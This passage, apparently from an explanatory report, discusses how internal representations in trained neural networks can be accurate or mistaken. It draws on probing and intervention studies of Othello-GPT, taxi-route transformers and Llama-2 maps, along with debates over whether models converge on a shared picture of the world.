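# Accuracy and error in the internal representations of learned models

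## What is a learned representation, and what would make it accurate?

A learned representation is an internal state of a trained system, such as a neural network, that stands for something else, like the position of a chess piece or the street corner a taxi has reached. These states form during training, and researchers discover them afterwards by examining the numbers the network computes. Cognitive scientists have long explained human and animal abilities by positing inner states of this kind, and they generally hold that such states must be capable of being wrong. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, gives the example of scrub jays that are wrong about where their food caches are. A state misrepresents something when it represents it as being a way it is not. Applying the idea of misrepresentation to a neural network takes some care, because nobody decided beforehand what the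 network's internal states were for.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained networks on rides through Manhattan. They took pickup and dropoff points from public taxi records and generated routes between them, in one version by wandering the streets at random. Each ride is a string of symbols giving the origin, the destination and then the turns (N, NW, E and so on), and the network predicts each turn from the symbols before it. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, later examined the network trained on random routes and identified internal states that go with particular intersections. Suppose a ride has reached corner A, but the state that normally goes with corner B is the most active. Something seems to be wrong inside the network, whatever turn it predicts.

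### Training, activations and probes

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic containing adjustable numbers, called parameters. The random-route network has about 1.5 billion of them. At each point in a ride, it produces a probability for every symbol that could come next, and training compares those probabilities with the turn the ride actually took. The penalty for a poor prediction is called the loss, and it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual turn. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. An optimization procedure then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this across the training set, which contained 91 million rides for random routes.

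The loss measures only how well the network predicts turns. The training data contain no street map and no record of which corner the taxi is passing at each step. Keeping track of the corner still helps, since the streets that meet there determine which turns are possible. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) describes the task as one that inherently requires tracking position. But the loss doesn't measure the internal state directly, so a state that puts the taxi at the wrong corner raises the loss only if it makes the predictions worse.

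Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. They change with every symbol, whereas parameters stay fixed once training ends. The random-route network has 48 layers, or successive stages of computation, and each layer produces a list of 1,600 activations for each symbol. This list is a point in a space of 1,600 dimensions. A direction in that space is a particular pattern of proportions among the numbers, and it can also be written as a list of 1,600 numbers. To find how active a direction is, one multiplies each activation by the matching number in the direction's list and adds up the results.

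An example with two activations instead of 1,600 shows how this works. Suppose the direction for corner A is (1, 0) and the direction for corner B is (0.6, 0.8). If the activations are (3, 1), A scores 3 and B scores 2.6. If they are (1, 2), A scores 1 and B scores 2.2, so B is now higher, but A's score is still above zero. Because the two directions overlap, activity along one also raises the score of the other. Some overlap is unavoidable in the real network, because Beckmann and his co-authors use 4,516 corner directions and a 1,600-dimensional space can hold only 1,600 directions at right angles to one another.

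Researchers can find the direction for a corner by averaging the activations over many moments when the taxi is at that corner, then subtracting the average over all corners. They can also use a probe, a small model trained to predict a chosen property from another model's activations. They record activations from rides where they know the taxi's position, fit the probe to some of those rides and test it on the rest. They usually keep the probe very simple, often a weighted sum, because a sufficiently complicated one might compute the position from remaining traces of the input. Its success would then reveal little about the network.

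The literature on such networks often asks whether they contain a world model: internal structure that mirrors the states of a domain and how they change, and that the system uses. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, set a lower bar by leaving change aside. Their condition, with one subscript dropped from each function, is

φ(w) = g(f(α(w)))

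Here w is the situation in the world, α turns it into input for the network, f is the network's computation up to some layer, and g is the probe. The function φ maps w directly to the property of interest, here the corner. The equation requires both routes to give the same answer. On the ride that has reached A while B is most active, the left side gives A and the right side gives B. This states the mismatch exactly, but it relies on φ and g, which the researchers chose.

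A probe can also succeed on information that the rest of the network ignores. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability* that decoding, in both brains and artificial networks, shows that information is present in an accessible format but not whether it affects behavior. Researchers test for an effect with an intervention, a deliberate change to the activations. Beckmann and his co-authors pick two corners that are each one move from the same destination but need different moves to reach it. When the ride arrives at the first corner, they subtract some of that corner's direction from the activations and add some of the second corner's. If the network then produces the turn that would be correct from the second corner, these directions affect which turn it produces.

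### Content and target

A representation's vehicle is the internal state that does the representing, and its content is what that state represents to be the case. In the taxi case, the vehicle is strong activity along the B direction, and the content involves corner B, a place in Manhattan. The two are easy to confuse. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use "feature" sometimes for a component inside the network and sometimes for a property of the input. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), the vehicles in a neural network are not generally individual neurons or even sets of them.

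Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, calls the condition under which a state represents accurately its satisfaction condition; this report calls it the accuracy condition. Whether a state is in error depends on what the network uses it for, as well as on its content. When the network uses the B state for a taxi that is somewhere else, it makes an error, even though corner B exists, with exactly the streets that it has, and nothing about B conflicts with the state's content.

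In *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, the philosopher Robert Cummins (1996) argues that "error lives in the gap between target and content." The target is what a representation is being used to represent on a given occasion, and the content is what it actually represents. Cummins imagines a chess program that looks ahead through a series of moves and needs to represent the position they lead to. It represents a different position, which happens to be a stalemate, and so rejects a move it had no reason to reject. The program's board represents the stalemate correctly, and is an error only because the program used it to represent another position.

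For the taxi, the content is corner B and the target is the taxi's current corner, which is A. Together they make the claim that the taxi is at B. This representation is accurate only if the taxi is at B, so on this ride it is wrong. On another ride, with the taxi at B, the same state would be correct. If the function of the B state on this occasion were instead to represent the destination, or the corner one block ahead, its activity at A might not be an error. Cummins makes the same point with Pavlov's dog. A bell produces a representation of food, which is correct if its target is what the dog expects but mistaken if its target is what the dog is hearing. A state needs both content and a target to be accurate or inaccurate. The distinction also applies to pictures. *Content and Target in Pictorial Representation* (2018) treats a picture as accurate when the content it expresses fits the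 scene that is its target.

The target of a representation is easier to identify in the chess program than in the taxi network. The chess programmer can create a variable named CURRENT_POSITION and design the rest of the program to treat whatever is stored there as the current position. Cummins uses this example to show how a target gets fixed. No one created such a variable in the taxi network, so it is a hypothesis that the target of the corner states is the taxi's present location. The hypothesis is plausible given the task, but it needs support from evidence about how the rest of the network uses those states.

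### Four ways to fail

People often say that a model "got it wrong" without saying where. They could mean at least four different things, and one can be true of a model when another is not.

The most visible error is a wrong output, where the network produces a turn that no street at corner A permits. This can happen even when the state for A is well ahead of the others, because rides are usually generated by sampling turns from the network's probabilities, and an illegal turn with a tiny probability will occasionally be drawn. On a random route, a legal turn that differs from the recorded one adds to the loss, but it is not evidence that the network's map is wrong, since even a perfect map would not make the next turn of a random walk predictable.

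In the opening example, B is most active at A, so the internal state is wrong. This error need not produce a wrong output. If the same turns are available at both corners, the network may confuse the corners and still make a legal turn, and anyone watching only the turns would miss the error. Whether errors of this kind explain the taxi network's actual failures is an experimental question, which Beckmann and his co-authors investigated.

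In other cases the state is right but the network does not use it. A probe can read corner A from the activations, yet the later layers compute the turn from something else, perhaps only the last few turns. Baker and colleagues distinguish whether a state carries information, whether that information is relevant to the system's goals, whether its format makes it usable, and whether the system uses it. A state can meet the first three conditions but not the fourth, in which case changing it would not change the output. It is hard to call such a state mistaken, and some theorists would deny that it is a representation at all.

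Finally, the network's representational scheme, the set of states and distinctions it can use to represent a domain, may be too coarse. If a network has only one state for all the corners where a taxi can go north or east, including A and B, it can't represent the taxi as being at A rather than B. In the chapter *More about Error*, Cummins says a system makes a forced error when it applies an element of its scheme to a target that no element represents. It makes an unforced error when it selects the wrong element even though its scheme contains the right one. Someone who has never heard of voles may be forced to mistake one for a mouse, but a zoologist who does so makes an unforced error.

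These two problems need different fixes. If the network has a state for A but B has outcompeted it, strengthening A may be enough. If the network has no state for A, it has to acquire a new distinction. Whether a scheme is too coarse, however, depends on what it is supposed to capture. The coarse state is inadequate if its target is the exact corner, but it may be entirely accurate if its target is only the set of turns available.

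### More and less accurate

We have so far treated a state as either right or wrong. That works for asking whether the taxi is at B, but many representations are better judged by degree. A map with one street missing is more accurate than a map with fifty missing, and an estimate that puts the taxi one block away is closer than one that puts it at the other end of Manhattan. Cummins proposes replacing correctness with accuracy for this reason. He adds that degrees of accuracy do not require degrees of truth, which are hard to make sense of. "The taxi is at B" is false when the taxi is at A, however near B is, but it can still be closer to the target than another false representation.

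How close a wrong corner is to A depends on the measure. If we count the legal turns a corner shares with A instead of the walking distance, a corner two miles away could be closer than the one next door. The strength of the B state doesn't measure the size of the error. In the toy example, B scored 2.2 and A scored 1, but those scores compare activity inside the network, not how far apart the corners are.

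Accuracy also differs from usefulness. Mistaking A for a corner with identical exits does no harm to the next turn, but it is still an error about where the taxi is. A very small error can be disastrous, and Cummins cites the annual deaths from mushroom poisoning. He also considers a field mouse that has to recognize hawks quickly. A fast system that mistakes many crows for hawks but never misses a hawk is less accurate than a slower, more discriminating one, yet it may serve the mouse better. If accuracy just meant whatever works, we could not say that the mouse benefits from giving up some accuracy.

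The taxi case leaves three questions open. One is what the B state represents. It might represent a particular intersection, a set of available turns, or a regularity in the strings of symbols that can't be neatly described in terms of streets. Correlation will not settle this, because a state that is sometimes active at B and sometimes at A could be said to represent "B or A", in which case neither activation would be an error.

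The network may also use different categories from the researchers'. They started with a list of intersections and looked for a direction to match each one, but the network may have learned to divide the same streets along boundaries that appear on no city map. Calling B an error at A also assumes that the state is supposed to track the taxi's current corner. That assumption needs a justification, which might come from the network's training, the way the network uses the state, or the purposes of the people who study it.

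## What evidence is there that learned representations match the world?

To check an internal state against the world, researchers need to know what the world was like when the state formed. Board games make this easy, because the moves played so far determine the position exactly. Much of the debate about world models goes back to one experiment with Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network only on lists of moves, then looked for a representation of the board in its internal states.

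### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change color. A list of moves shows which squares are occupied, but one has to replay the game to find each disc's color, because a disc can change color many times.

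The network, Othello-GPT, has 8 layers of 512 activations. Its main training set contained 20 million games of randomly chosen legal moves. Each move was one of 60 symbols, one for every square except the four in the center, which start with discs on them. Nothing in the data indicated which squares were neighbors, or that there was a board at all. On new games, the network's top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that it hadn't just memorized games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. That copy's error rate was 0.02%.

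The researchers then trained probes to classify every square as black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. Probes that computed a weighted sum of the activations never got below 20% error. Slightly more complex probes, with one intermediate layer, misclassified only 1.7% of squares when applied to the network's seventh layer. The same kind of probe misclassified 26.2% of squares when applied to an untrained network of the same design. This comparison matters because even an untrained network passes on some information about the moves.

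The researchers then picked a partial game and one disc, and adjusted the network's activations in small steps until the probe classified that disc as the other color. They had to repeat this at each later layer, because the network could otherwise partly restore the original board from the moves. If the edited board had N legal moves, they compared these with the network's top N moves and counted every move wrongly included or left out. Editing the activations reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on 1,000 other boards that no legal game can reach.

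After such an edit, the network's internal state misrepresents the game actually played, and the network produces moves that would be legal if that state were accurate. The unreachable boards make the result more convincing, since the network can't have memorized moves for positions that never occur.

### "Mine" and "yours"

Li and colleagues concluded that the network did not represent the board in a simple linear form, but this conclusion depended on the categories they had chosen. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same network but replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", from the current player's perspective. Weighted-sum probes then classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% using the old labels.

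The old labels failed because a weighted sum has fixed weights, so it cannot reverse its output on every other move. Suppose strong activity along some direction goes with the disc on C4 belonging to the current player. The same activity then goes with a black disc on black's turns and a white disc on white's turns. A weighted sum can still distinguish empty squares from occupied ones. A probe that identified every empty square and assigned disc colors at random would be correct about 76% of the time, close to what the old probes achieved.

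The network therefore categorized the board's squares differently than the researchers did. Its categories are just as accurate, since "mine" and "yours" determine the colors once we know whose turn it is. But a "mine" state for C4 that is correct on one move would be wrong on the next, even if nobody had flipped the disc. Nanda and colleagues warn more generally about "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. They imagine a network that computes gravity and contains a neuron tracking the square of the distance between two objects. Newton's law requires that square, but someone who expected the neuron to track distance might think its measurement was distorted.

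The new categories also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues could flip a disc by adding the "mine" direction to the activations, or remove it by adding the "empty" direction. They also found a direction for discs that the latest move had flipped, and subtracting it partly undid the flip. The table gives the average number of errors per test, counted as before.

| Edit | Without the edit | With the edit |
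|---|---|---|
| Change one disc, reachable boards (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Change one disc, unreachable boards (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change one disc (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Edit the board late in the game (Nanda and colleagues) | 1.99 | 0.11 |
| Subtract the "flipped" direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 1.69 | 0.49 |

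The network's internal board explains only part of its behavior. If the network always computed its moves from this board, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves, but from about the thirtieth move onward, the legal moves increasingly appeared first. The probes also became less accurate late in the game. By then most of the remaining empty squares are likely to be legal moves, so a cruder rule may be enough to keep play legal even when the internal board is imperfect. Editing the board at this stage still changed the network's moves as expected, which suggests that the network uses the board alongside some shortcut.

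Later work has mostly strengthened the original finding. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different designs on Othello. Using an unsupervised method, they matched the models' internal states to the board with up to 99% accuracy, and they found very similar board features across models. However, when three of the Othello-GPT researchers set out to define "world model" in 2025, they accepted that the network also relies on brittle rules of thumb.

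### Maps and dates in a language model

Othello-GPT learned one small world from complete records of it, whereas language models train on text about almost everything, much of it incomplete or wrong. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tested whether the Llama-2 models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, represent the locations of real places. They gave the models the names of 39,585 places around the world, with separate sets for the United States and New York City, and recorded the activations at the end of each name. They then trained weighted-sum probes to predict latitude and longitude from those activations. They used the same method to predict the dates of historical figures' deaths, artworks and news headlines.

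Their main measure of success is called R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

A probe that always predicts the average location scores 0, and a perfect probe scores 1. In the largest model, the probes scored 0.911 for places worldwide, 0.864 for places in the United States and 0.359 for places in New York City. Scores for dates ranged from 0.746 for headlines to 0.885 for artworks. More complex probes did hardly any better. Scores dropped when random words came before the name.

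A high score still doesn't mean that the model contains a map. Gurnee and Tegmark describe how a probe could construct one itself. Suppose the model only has a direction for each country, which is active when a place is in that country. The probe can learn to multiply activity along the France direction by the latitude of the center of France, and likewise for every other country. It would then put all French towns in the same spot, but it would still score well on a world map because most of the variation is between countries.

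To test for this, they trained probes with one country left out, then tested them on that country. For each place, they counted the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Chance would give an error of 0.5. In the largest model, leaving countries out raised the error for the world from 0.071 to 0.164. For boroughs of New York, it rose from 0.262 to 0.433, which is not far below chance. The probes tended to place locations in a missing country in the right direction relative to the rest of the map, but not at the right coordinates.

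Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the model has learned features of location and that the probe memorizes how to convert them into latitude and longitude. They can't rule out a hierarchy of yes-or-no features for regions that don't follow national borders. The conversion also makes mistakes harder to trace, because if the probe puts Lyon in the wrong place, the error could be in the model's state or in the probe.

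They also found single neurons that responded to location or date without being trained to do so. In the 7-billion-parameter model, they fixed one time neuron at different values while the model completed sentences giving the year of a famous song, film or book. The predicted decade changed with the neuron's value. This is evidence that the neuron affects the model's output, but only for dates in one kind of sentence. The Othello experiments were much more thorough, since they involved changing individual squares and checking the whole set of legal moves that should follow.

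### Conditions for a world model

The 2025 definition from Li and colleagues is meant to separate results like these from trivial ones. It requires a match between the world and what a probe reads from the network, along with other conditions.

Researchers must decide in advance which kinds of simple probe to allow, and the property they probe for should also be a simple function of the world, or at least one a person can understand. Without these limits, almost any network would count as containing a model of almost anything.

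Li and colleagues call a world model *learned* if no function as simple as the one that reads a property from the network's internal state can read it directly from the network's input. Counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear model of geography, so they hold that more work is needed before anyone can call Gurnee and Tegmark's maps learned. In Othello, a weighted sum over the list of moves is enough to determine whether a square is occupied, so a model of occupancy isn't learned in this sense. Such a sum can't determine a disc's color, which depends on how later moves interact.

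*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) examined two networks that learn to simulate Atari games from images of the screen. In Breakout, linear probes recovered the position of the player's paddle almost perfectly from both networks, but a probe on the raw pixels also did, with an R² of 0.9989. For the ball's horizontal position, a probe on the pixels scored −1.31, which is worse than always guessing the average, while a probe on the best layer of one network scored 0.85.

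A world model is *emergent* if no simple function can compute it from the network's output either. A model of sentiment isn't emergent in a network whose task is to report whether a review is positive, because the output already gives the sentiment. A world model is *causal* if changing it changes some aspect of the output as predicted. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a network that an earlier team had trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. The team found one neuron that tracked sentiment, and they could make the network write positive or negative text by fixing that neuron's value. A causal model can be partial, as this one is, because sentiment alone doesn't determine the next character.

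Finally, a world model can be *local*, meaning that it applies only in some situations. Li and colleagues suspect that this is the most we can expect from general-purpose systems. They allow the match to be approximate, as it must be for any real network. But they do not count good performance as sufficient, because a program could predict every tic-tac-toe position from a lookup table without modeling the game.

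### What a successful probe leaves open

Probe results also call for caution because a linear probe can read a property from an untrained network's activations even when it cannot read that property directly from the input. Each activation in such a network is an arbitrary function of the input, and with enough activations, some weighted sum of them will approximate almost any smooth function.

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, tested linear probes on points in a square. They scrambled the two coordinates of each point and passed the result through small networks. Once an untrained network had about 100 activations, a linear probe could recover the original coordinates almost perfectly, as well as it could from a trained network.

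Predicting the activations from the coordinates, rather than the reverse, measures how much of the network's activity the coordinates account for. In networks with 1,024 activations, the R² for this prediction was about 0.2 without training, 0.78 with ordinary training, and 0.99 when training also penalized large weights. The usual R², for predicting the coordinates from the activations, was close to 1 in all three cases. A probe can therefore succeed whether the property is the main thing that organizes the activations or one of many that affect them only slightly.

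They also tested networks that process images. On drawn scenes with people and animals, probes recovered the figures' positions from DINOv3 with an R² of 0.88. In the reverse direction, R² was only 0.18, still well above the 0.02 for an untrained copy. When they trained probes on scenes in one drawing style and tested them on another, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65. For the untrained copy it fell from 0.51 to 0.23, so the trained network kept its advantage when the style changed.

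Probes may still be useful despite these results. A state that accounts for little of the total activity may still control the output, and Kutluozen and colleagues note that their tests can give a low score to a property that a network encodes faithfully along a curve. They leave the Othello and space-and-time probes to future work. For Othello-GPT, the comparison with an untrained network partly answers the worry that any 512 activations would be enough for a probe to read the board, because the probe got a quarter of the squares wrong on the untrained network.

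Changing a representation can provide evidence that a network uses it, but the strength of that evidence depends on what researchers measure afterwards. Zhang shifted the activations of one Atari network along the direction a probe had found for the ball. The further he shifted them, the more the network's predictions changed, with a correlation of 0.97. This shows that the predictions are sensitive to that direction, but Zhang measured only the size of the change, not whether the network predicted the ball in its new position. A large enough shift in many other directions might also have changed the predictions. The Othello tests are stronger because they compare the network's moves with the exact set of legal moves on the edited board.

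Even a successful edit of this kind shows only what happens when researchers put a false state into the network, not whether the network's ordinary mistakes come from false states it forms itself.

### Agreement between models

Researchers use probes to compare a model with labels they supply. They can also compare models with each other. If networks with different designs and training data develop the same internal organization, this might be because they have all learned about the same world.

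Kernel alignment compares two models by comparing the relations each one has between its inputs. Activations can't be compared one by one, because the models may have different numbers of them and there is no reason the fifth activation in one should correspond to the fifth in the other. For example, one model might give the names Paris, Lyon and Osaka the activations (2, 0), (2, 1) and (0, 2), while another gives them (0, 0, 2), (1, 0, 2) and (2, 0, 0). Multiplying matching numbers and adding the results measures how similar a model's activations are for two cities. In both models, Paris and Lyon score 4, Paris and Osaka score 0, and Lyon and Osaka score 2. A model's kernel is the table of these scores.

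The remaining step is to compare the kernels. In centered kernel alignment, a common version, one first subtracts the average from each activation so that only differences between inputs count. Writing K and L for the two kernels, the alignment is

Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where i and j run over all the inputs. It is 1 if the kernels are identical or differ only in scale, as they do here. To compare a vision model with a language model, researchers give one of them pictures and the other captions of the same pictures.

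Another measure compares each input's nearest neighbors across models. It takes the k inputs with the most similar activations in each model and calculates the share of these neighbors that the models have in common. It leaves out how far away the neighbors are and all inputs that are not neighbors.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues reported that models' representations became more aligned as the models became larger and more capable, even between vision and language models. They hypothesize that the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) illustrates this idea by depicting images, text and brain activity as projections of one underlying reality.

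The supporting argument concerns an idealized learner that gives high similarity to things that occur together and low similarity to random pairs. According to *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026), the kernel of such a learner approaches the pointwise mutual information of events in the world. For two events a and b this is

log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))]

If rain and umbrellas occur together four times as often as they would by chance, the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 1.4. A learner that saw only photographs and one that saw only sentences would both reach this value if photographs and sentences recorded the events in the same proportions. The proportions may differ, however, because people who write captions may leave out the rain.

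The same paper proves a related theorem for a family of networks that people train in practice. If both kinds of data come from one world, and the training pairs relate the same states of that world, the learned representations are identical up to a rotation. Rotating activations doesn't change their kernel, so the alignment would be perfect. But the theorem assumes a common source, so it cannot establish that this source is the world itself rather than, say, a set of records that both kinds of data depend on.

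### The corrected measurements

The width and depth of large models can raise alignment scores even when the models have nothing in common (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*).

Even unrelated activations show some alignment, because with a limited number of inputs there are always some accidental correlations. Wider layers, which have more activations, provide more of them. For centered kernel alignment, the score that unrelated models get by chance grows roughly with the number of activations divided by the number of inputs. Neighbor overlap is much less vulnerable, because its chance level is k/(n − 1) for k neighbors and n inputs. With 10 neighbors and 1,001 inputs, that is 1%, regardless of width.

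Comparisons between deeper models tend to produce higher scores by chance. Researchers usually don't know which layers to compare, so they try every pair and report the best score. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs to try, and two with 48 layers each have 2,304.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by randomly shuffling one model's activations so that they are matched to the wrong inputs. A caption about a dog might then be paired with a picture of a bridge. Any remaining alignment is accidental, so repeating the shuffle many times shows how high a score chance can produce. They set scores below a threshold near the top of this range to zero and rescale the rest so that perfect agreement still scores 1. To correct for depth, they repeat the entire search for the best pair of layers after every shuffle.

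After this correction, the convergence indicated by kernel alignment largely disappeared. Neighbor overlap between vision and language models remained significant, but similarity in the distances between neighbors did not. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which items are near each other. For example, two models might both place Lyon among the nearest neighbors of Paris but differ in how near they place it and in how they position the cities of Europe relative to those of Asia.

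Two other papers support this narrower conclusion. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) rank standards of agreement from weak to strong. They argue that the Platonic hypothesis is a claim of agreement by the strongest standard, but that its evidence comes from neighbor overlap, which is close to the weakest. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that more capable language models, including newer ones, still align better with vision models as long as the captions are clean and informative. However, alignment between vision and language models is still well below alignment between models of the same kind.

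### Why agreement does not fix content

Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that even if the original measurements had survived intact, they wouldn't show what the models represent. Kernel alignment shows that two systems organize their inputs in similar ways, but it gives no reason to say that a particular state represents dogs, rather than a pattern of light that dogs usually reflect, or dogs together with the horses that trigger the same state in poor lighting. Without such a reason, nothing distinguishes a correct activation from a mistaken one, as with the taxi state that might represent "B or A".

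Landau and Keren direct this criticism at the strong reading of the hypothesis, on which convergence is evidence that models are recovering the structure of reality. They accept a more modest reading, as a claim about shared statistical structure. To support the strong reading, they think researchers would have to identify the particular states that carry content, explain how those states contribute to success and failure at a task, and trace their causal role in the network. Unlike measurements of alignment, the Othello edits do some of this.

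They also cite the corrected measurements in support of their view, which is less convincing. They take Gröger and colleagues to have shown that larger models contain more accidental correlations between activations and properties of the world, but the correction concerns accidental similarity between models. It weakens the evidence for convergence. The objection about content doesn't depend on the correction and would apply equally to the neighbor overlap that remains.

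### Two models and one faulty atlas

Three towns, Ash, Beck and Cove, lie in that order along a straight road. Beck is 10 km from Ash, and Cove is 50 km from Ash. An atlas mistakenly swaps the positions of Beck and Cove, and two models learn the towns' positions from it. One model has an activation equal to a town's distance from Ash in the atlas, in kilometers. The other has an activation that decreases as that distance increases, on a different scale.

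| | Ash | Beck | Cove |
|---|---|---|---|
| True position (km) | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| Position in the atlas (km) | 0 | 50 | 10 |
| Activation in the first model | 0 | 50 | 10 |
| Activation in the second model | 100 | 0 | 80 |

The centered kernel alignment between the two models is exactly 1, but the alignment of either model with the true positions, treated as a third set of activations, is 0.02. The models also agree on the neighbor measure. Both have Cove as the nearest neighbor of Ash, Ash as the nearest neighbor of Cove, and Cove as the nearest neighbor of Beck, and all three are wrong. Since the models have learned the atlas perfectly, these errors would not show up in their training loss either.

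A probe would reveal the error only if the person training it had the right labels. A linear probe on either model would have an R² of 1 with positions from the atlas as labels, and 0.02 with positions from a survey. Gurnee and Tegmark scored the map in Llama-2 against coordinates from public databases, so their probe would reveal errors in the map only if those coordinates were right.

Agreement between models is better evidence of accuracy when they learned from independent sources, because such sources are unlikely to contain the same mistake. Training more models on the same data adds no evidence that the data is accurate. Gröger and colleagues note that earlier work attributes convergence partly to the distribution of the training data, and large collections of text and images can easily repeat the same errors.

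The atlas also illustrates the problem of content. So far we have assumed that the name "Beck" produces a state that represents Beck. Suppose instead that this state represents Cove, and that the state produced by "Cove" represents Beck. Both models then match the road perfectly, with an alignment of 1, but have the names wrong. The pattern of similarities is the same under either assignment, so we can't use it to determine which mistake the models have made. How each model uses the states could help us decide, for example whether it plans a 50 km trip when the destination is the town that people call Beck.

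## When a model fails, is its internal representation wrong?

When a network trained on taxi routes makes an illegal turn, the cause may be a false internal map, a wrong position on an accurate map, or poor use of a correct internal state. Two groups of researchers reached opposite conclusions about one such network. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* concluded in 2024 that the network's map of Manhattan was incoherent. Beckmann and colleagues, in a preprint of September 2026, reported an accurate map inside it.

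### A street map rebuilt from the outputs

The 2024 researchers trained three networks: one on random routes, one on the shortest route between each pickup and dropoff, and one on "noisy" shortest routes, which they found after randomly changing street lengths to imitate traffic. All three networks passed the usual tests. Nearly all their top choices were legal turns, and a probe on the last layer identified the taxi's current corner at least 91% of the time.

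The researchers distrusted tests of a single turn because a very poor model can pass them. They imagined a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 squares high, until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random and keeps no record of the board will choose a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. Two positions in this game can permit the same moves for hundreds of turns before a move becomes legal in one and illegal in the other. The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a classic result about systems with a finite number of states, guarantees that for any two states, some sequence of moves is legal from one but not the other, provided the description of the system contains no redundant states.

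They based two tests on this theorem. The compression test checks whether the network allows the same continuations after two routes that reach the same corner with the same destination. A turn counts as allowed if its probability is above 1%. The distinction test checks whether the network allows the continuations that separate routes leading to different states. A perfect map would score 1 on every measure in this table.

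| Training routes | Top turn is legal | Probe finds the corner | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The researchers also tried to draw the map that the random-route network seemed to be using. They had it generate rides for 6,400 pairs of origins and destinations, and fitted streets to the turns. Their algorithm kept Manhattan's real corners and added a false street only when no real one could account for a turn. The resulting map still had streets pointing in impossible directions and crossing over one another. As a control, they took rides that followed the true map, mislabeled turns at random at the network's error rate, and rebuilt a map from those rides. This map was much closer to the real one.

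This control is good evidence against random slips in writing out the turns. It doesn't rule out that the model has an accurate map but makes errors about where the taxi is, because those errors would produce turns that belong to some other corner rather than random ones.

The failures mattered when the researchers overrode some of the networks' turns with random legal ones, as a road closure might. Overriding 1% of turns made about a third of the shortest-route network's rides invalid. The random-route network did much better, and still produced valid rides 74% of the time when they overrode three quarters of its turns.

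### A street map inside the network

Beckmann and colleagues used the random-route network's activations to infer the taxi's position on new rides, picking the corner whose average activations were closest to the current ones. At layer 18, this method was at least 90% accurate for 99.6% of the corners that came up.

They then used the edit described earlier to change the network's internal representation of the taxi's position from one corner to another. On a sample of 200 rides, the network produced the turn that would be correct from the new corner 93% of the time. It produced that turn 8% of the time when a random corner's direction was inserted, and never without an edit. The edit worked in more than half of the trials for 94% of the corners they could test.

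A map must include the streets between corners as well as the corners themselves, so Beckmann and his co-authors used two tests to check whether the network represented the streets. In the steering test, they inserted one corner's direction into an otherwise averaged input, gave the network a move, and recorded which corner's direction gained the most activity afterwards. The correct next corner came first for 76.6% of 8,934 streets and was among the top five for 93.3%. They also trained one linear probe for each type of move to predict the next corner from the activations during ordinary rides. On corners held out of training, the probes predicted the right neighbor 89.2% of the time, even for turns the taxi didn't take. Probes trained on shuffled answers were right 0.03% of the time.

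The evidence for streets is therefore strong, though weaker than the evidence for corners. The steering test also has a problem that appeared in a smaller network, where its score fell later in training while the probe's score kept rising. The researchers suspect that the artificial input becomes unsuitable as the network learns to rely on several past positions, because the input supplies only one.

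They also found a separate state, which they call a goal compass, that encodes the direction of the destination. When they deleted it, at least 99.5% of turns remained legal, but the share of the longest rides that reached their destination fell from 94% to 23%. A network can therefore fail to reach a destination even when its map and its position on the map are correct.

### How the wrong corner wins

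Destinations in the map reconstruction were typically 32 moves away, compared with 9 in training. The network still reached the destination in 81% of the reconstruction rides, and its activations identified the correct corner 99% of the time, but it made an illegal turn in 8.5% of rides. More than half of these failures happened when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go. Only 0.1% of the moments in ordinary rides fit that description.

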